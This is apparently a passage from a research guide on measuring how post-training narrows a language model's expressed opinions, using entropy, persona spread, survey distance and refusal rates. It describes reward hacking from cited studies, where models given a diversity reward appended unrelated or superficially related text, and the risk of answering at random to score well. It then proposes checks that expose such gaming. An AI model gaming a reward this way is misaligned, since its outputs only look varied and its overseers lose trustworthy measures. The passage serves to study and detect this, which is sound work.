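| Wasserstein distance from the survey | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Stance shares (support / oppose / both sides) | 40 / 38 / 22% | 37 / 33 / 30% | 62 / 12 / 26% | 63 / 11 / 26% |
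| Persona spread | 0.08 bits | 0.62 bits | 0.60 bits | 0.28 bits |
| Persona spread, comparison runs | 0.08 bits | 0.60 bits | 0.61 bits | 0.60 bits |
| Refusal rate | 2% | 4% | 5% | 21% |

Persona spread is the mutual information between persona and answer, where each persona's profile states a view on the question. The entropies, distances, stance shares and persona spread exclude refusals and use only questions that every checkpoint answered.

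In round 1, entropy falls by 0.22, but it also falls by 0.20 in the comparison runs, and the model stops guessing on factual questions. The model has mostly learned to understand the questions and follow instructions. The shorter distance from the survey and the jump in persona spread fit this interpretation.

In round 2, by contrast, entropy falls by 0.23 in the trained runs and by 0.02 in the comparison runs, so the data accounts for a fall of 0.21. If the standard deviation across runs within each group is 0.04, the 95% interval is 0.15 to 0.27. The distance from the survey more than doubles, and opposition drops from 33% to 12%. To test whether this is only sharpening, the researcher raises the temperature until the mean entropy is back at 0.71. The distance is then 0.31, still well above 0.18, so the model also favours different answers. The default answers have narrowed and shifted,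 but persona spread hardly changes, so the model still gives the missing answers when a profile calls for them.

In round 3, persona spread falls by more than half while the comparison runs stay level, and the refusal rate quadruples. Entropy stays flat, so someone who tracked only entropy would conclude that the round was harmless. The model has become worse at expressing views it no longer gives by default. This can't be because the model is avoiding stereotypes, since the profiles state the views outright.

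Together, the results show that the model's expressed views narrowed in round 2 and became harder to recover in round 3. Comparing only the first and last entropies would show a fall of 0.46, nearly half of it from round 1.

### Reading combinations of measures

| Change between two checkpoints | Most likely reading | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy down on contested and factual questions alike | The model has learned to understand the questions | Comparison runs |
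| Entropy down, persona spread unchanged | Default answers have narrowed, but other views remain available | Profiles that state a view |
| Entropy unchanged, persona spread down | The model follows requested perspectives less well, or stereotypes less | Stated views against hints such as age |
| Entropy unchanged, distance from the survey up | The model's views have shifted without narrowing | Which answers gained |
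| Entropy down, distance from the survey down | The model was more varied than the public | Divided and near-consensus questions separately |
| Wording diversity up, stance diversity down | The model puts fewer opinions in more ways | Stance labels from people |
| Stance entropy down, more answers with both sides | Variety may have moved inside single answers | Total number of views across all answers |
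| Refusals up, entropy of the other answers unchanged | The model answers less often, with no sign of narrowing where it does | Same questions at both checkpoints |
| Entropy up on contested and factual questions alike | The model answers more randomly | Tests of knowledge |

These readings assume that nobody has trained the model to score well on the measures.

### When developers train against a diversity score

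The easiest way for a model to raise the entropy of its survey answers is to answer at random. If the public is evenly split on a yes-or-no question, a model that effectively picks at random has the highest possible entropy and zero distance from the public, without representing any coherent view.

Something similar happened with free text in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), which rewarded models for quality and variety of meaning together. On school mathematics, with a reward for the correct final answer, the model learned to solve the problem and then add unrelated text, which made its answers look varied. When the researchers scaled the diversity reward by how closely the answer resembled the question, the model added only superficially related text instead. It stopped adding such text when a reward model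 scored the whole response.

Giving diversity too much weight lowered quality. In one setting of the instruction-following experiment, the share of distinct four-word sequences rose from 0.69 to 0.96 while the quality score fell from 6.56 to 3.44.

The choice of diversity score matters too. Chen and colleagues asked models to recommend a city 100 times. The model trained on quality alone named Tokyo 97 times. A model rewarded for the average distance between pairs of answers named New Orleans or Asheville 85 times, since two clusters that are far apart score well. A model rewarded for the volume spanned by the embeddings of all its answers named 11 cities. The effective numbers of cities, by the inverse Simpson index, were 1.1, 2.6 and 3.4 respectively. For opinions, a reward for pairwise distance could likewise favour two opposed extremes with nothing in between.

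Training for diversity doesn't have to lower quality. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports gains in both quality and novelty over training for quality alone. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) gives the diversity reward only to answers above a quality threshold set for each prompt, and penalises excessive length and faulty formatting. The threshold filters out nonsense, but it can't detect a model that picks a side at random and writes a good essay for it.

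### Checks that expose random variety

The control questions are the simplest way to check whether a model has learned to answer at random, because such a model may also give more varied answers to factual questions, such as ones about the days of the week.

Another check compares agreement within and between questions. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, used it on models that they had trained to give advice acceptable to everyone affected. They wanted to rule out that the models endorsed or criticised users at random. If pᵢ is the share of "yes" answers to question i,

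agreement within questions = average of pᵢ² + (1 − pᵢ)²

agreement within − agreement between = 2 × variance of pᵢ across questions

Suppose that 90%, 50% and 10% of the public say yes to three questions. A model that matches these shares has a gap of 21 points, while a model that answers yes or no with equal probability has a gap of 0. Using few samples inflates the gap, because the formula counts each answer as agreeing with itself. With ten such random answers per question, this adds 5 points, the baseline that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report for two of their four datasets. On disputes in which users asked whether they were in the wrong, their trained model had a gap of 18 points.

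The gap shows that answers depend on the question, but not that they are consistent with each other. To test consistency, a researcher can ask two linked questions in one conversation, such as whether the country should admit more immigrants and whether it should issue fewer visas. A model that answers each question at random contradicts itself in half of the conversations, while a model that keeps to one view within each conversation rarely does, even if its answers to each question also split evenly across conversations. Profiles that state a view also test for this, since random answers won't depend on the profile.

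Developers could also train models to do well on these checks, so some questions and at least one measure should be withheld from them. Even picking the best-scoring of twenty checkpoints is a mild form of optimisation, so the final test needs material that played no part in the choice. *Sample What You Say* (2026) follows part of this advice. It trained a model to draw answers in given proportions, some of them from GlobalOpinionQA, and tested it on opinion questions that never appeared in training. But its prompts state the target proportions, so a good result shows that the model can follow them without showing whether it knows how opinion is divided.
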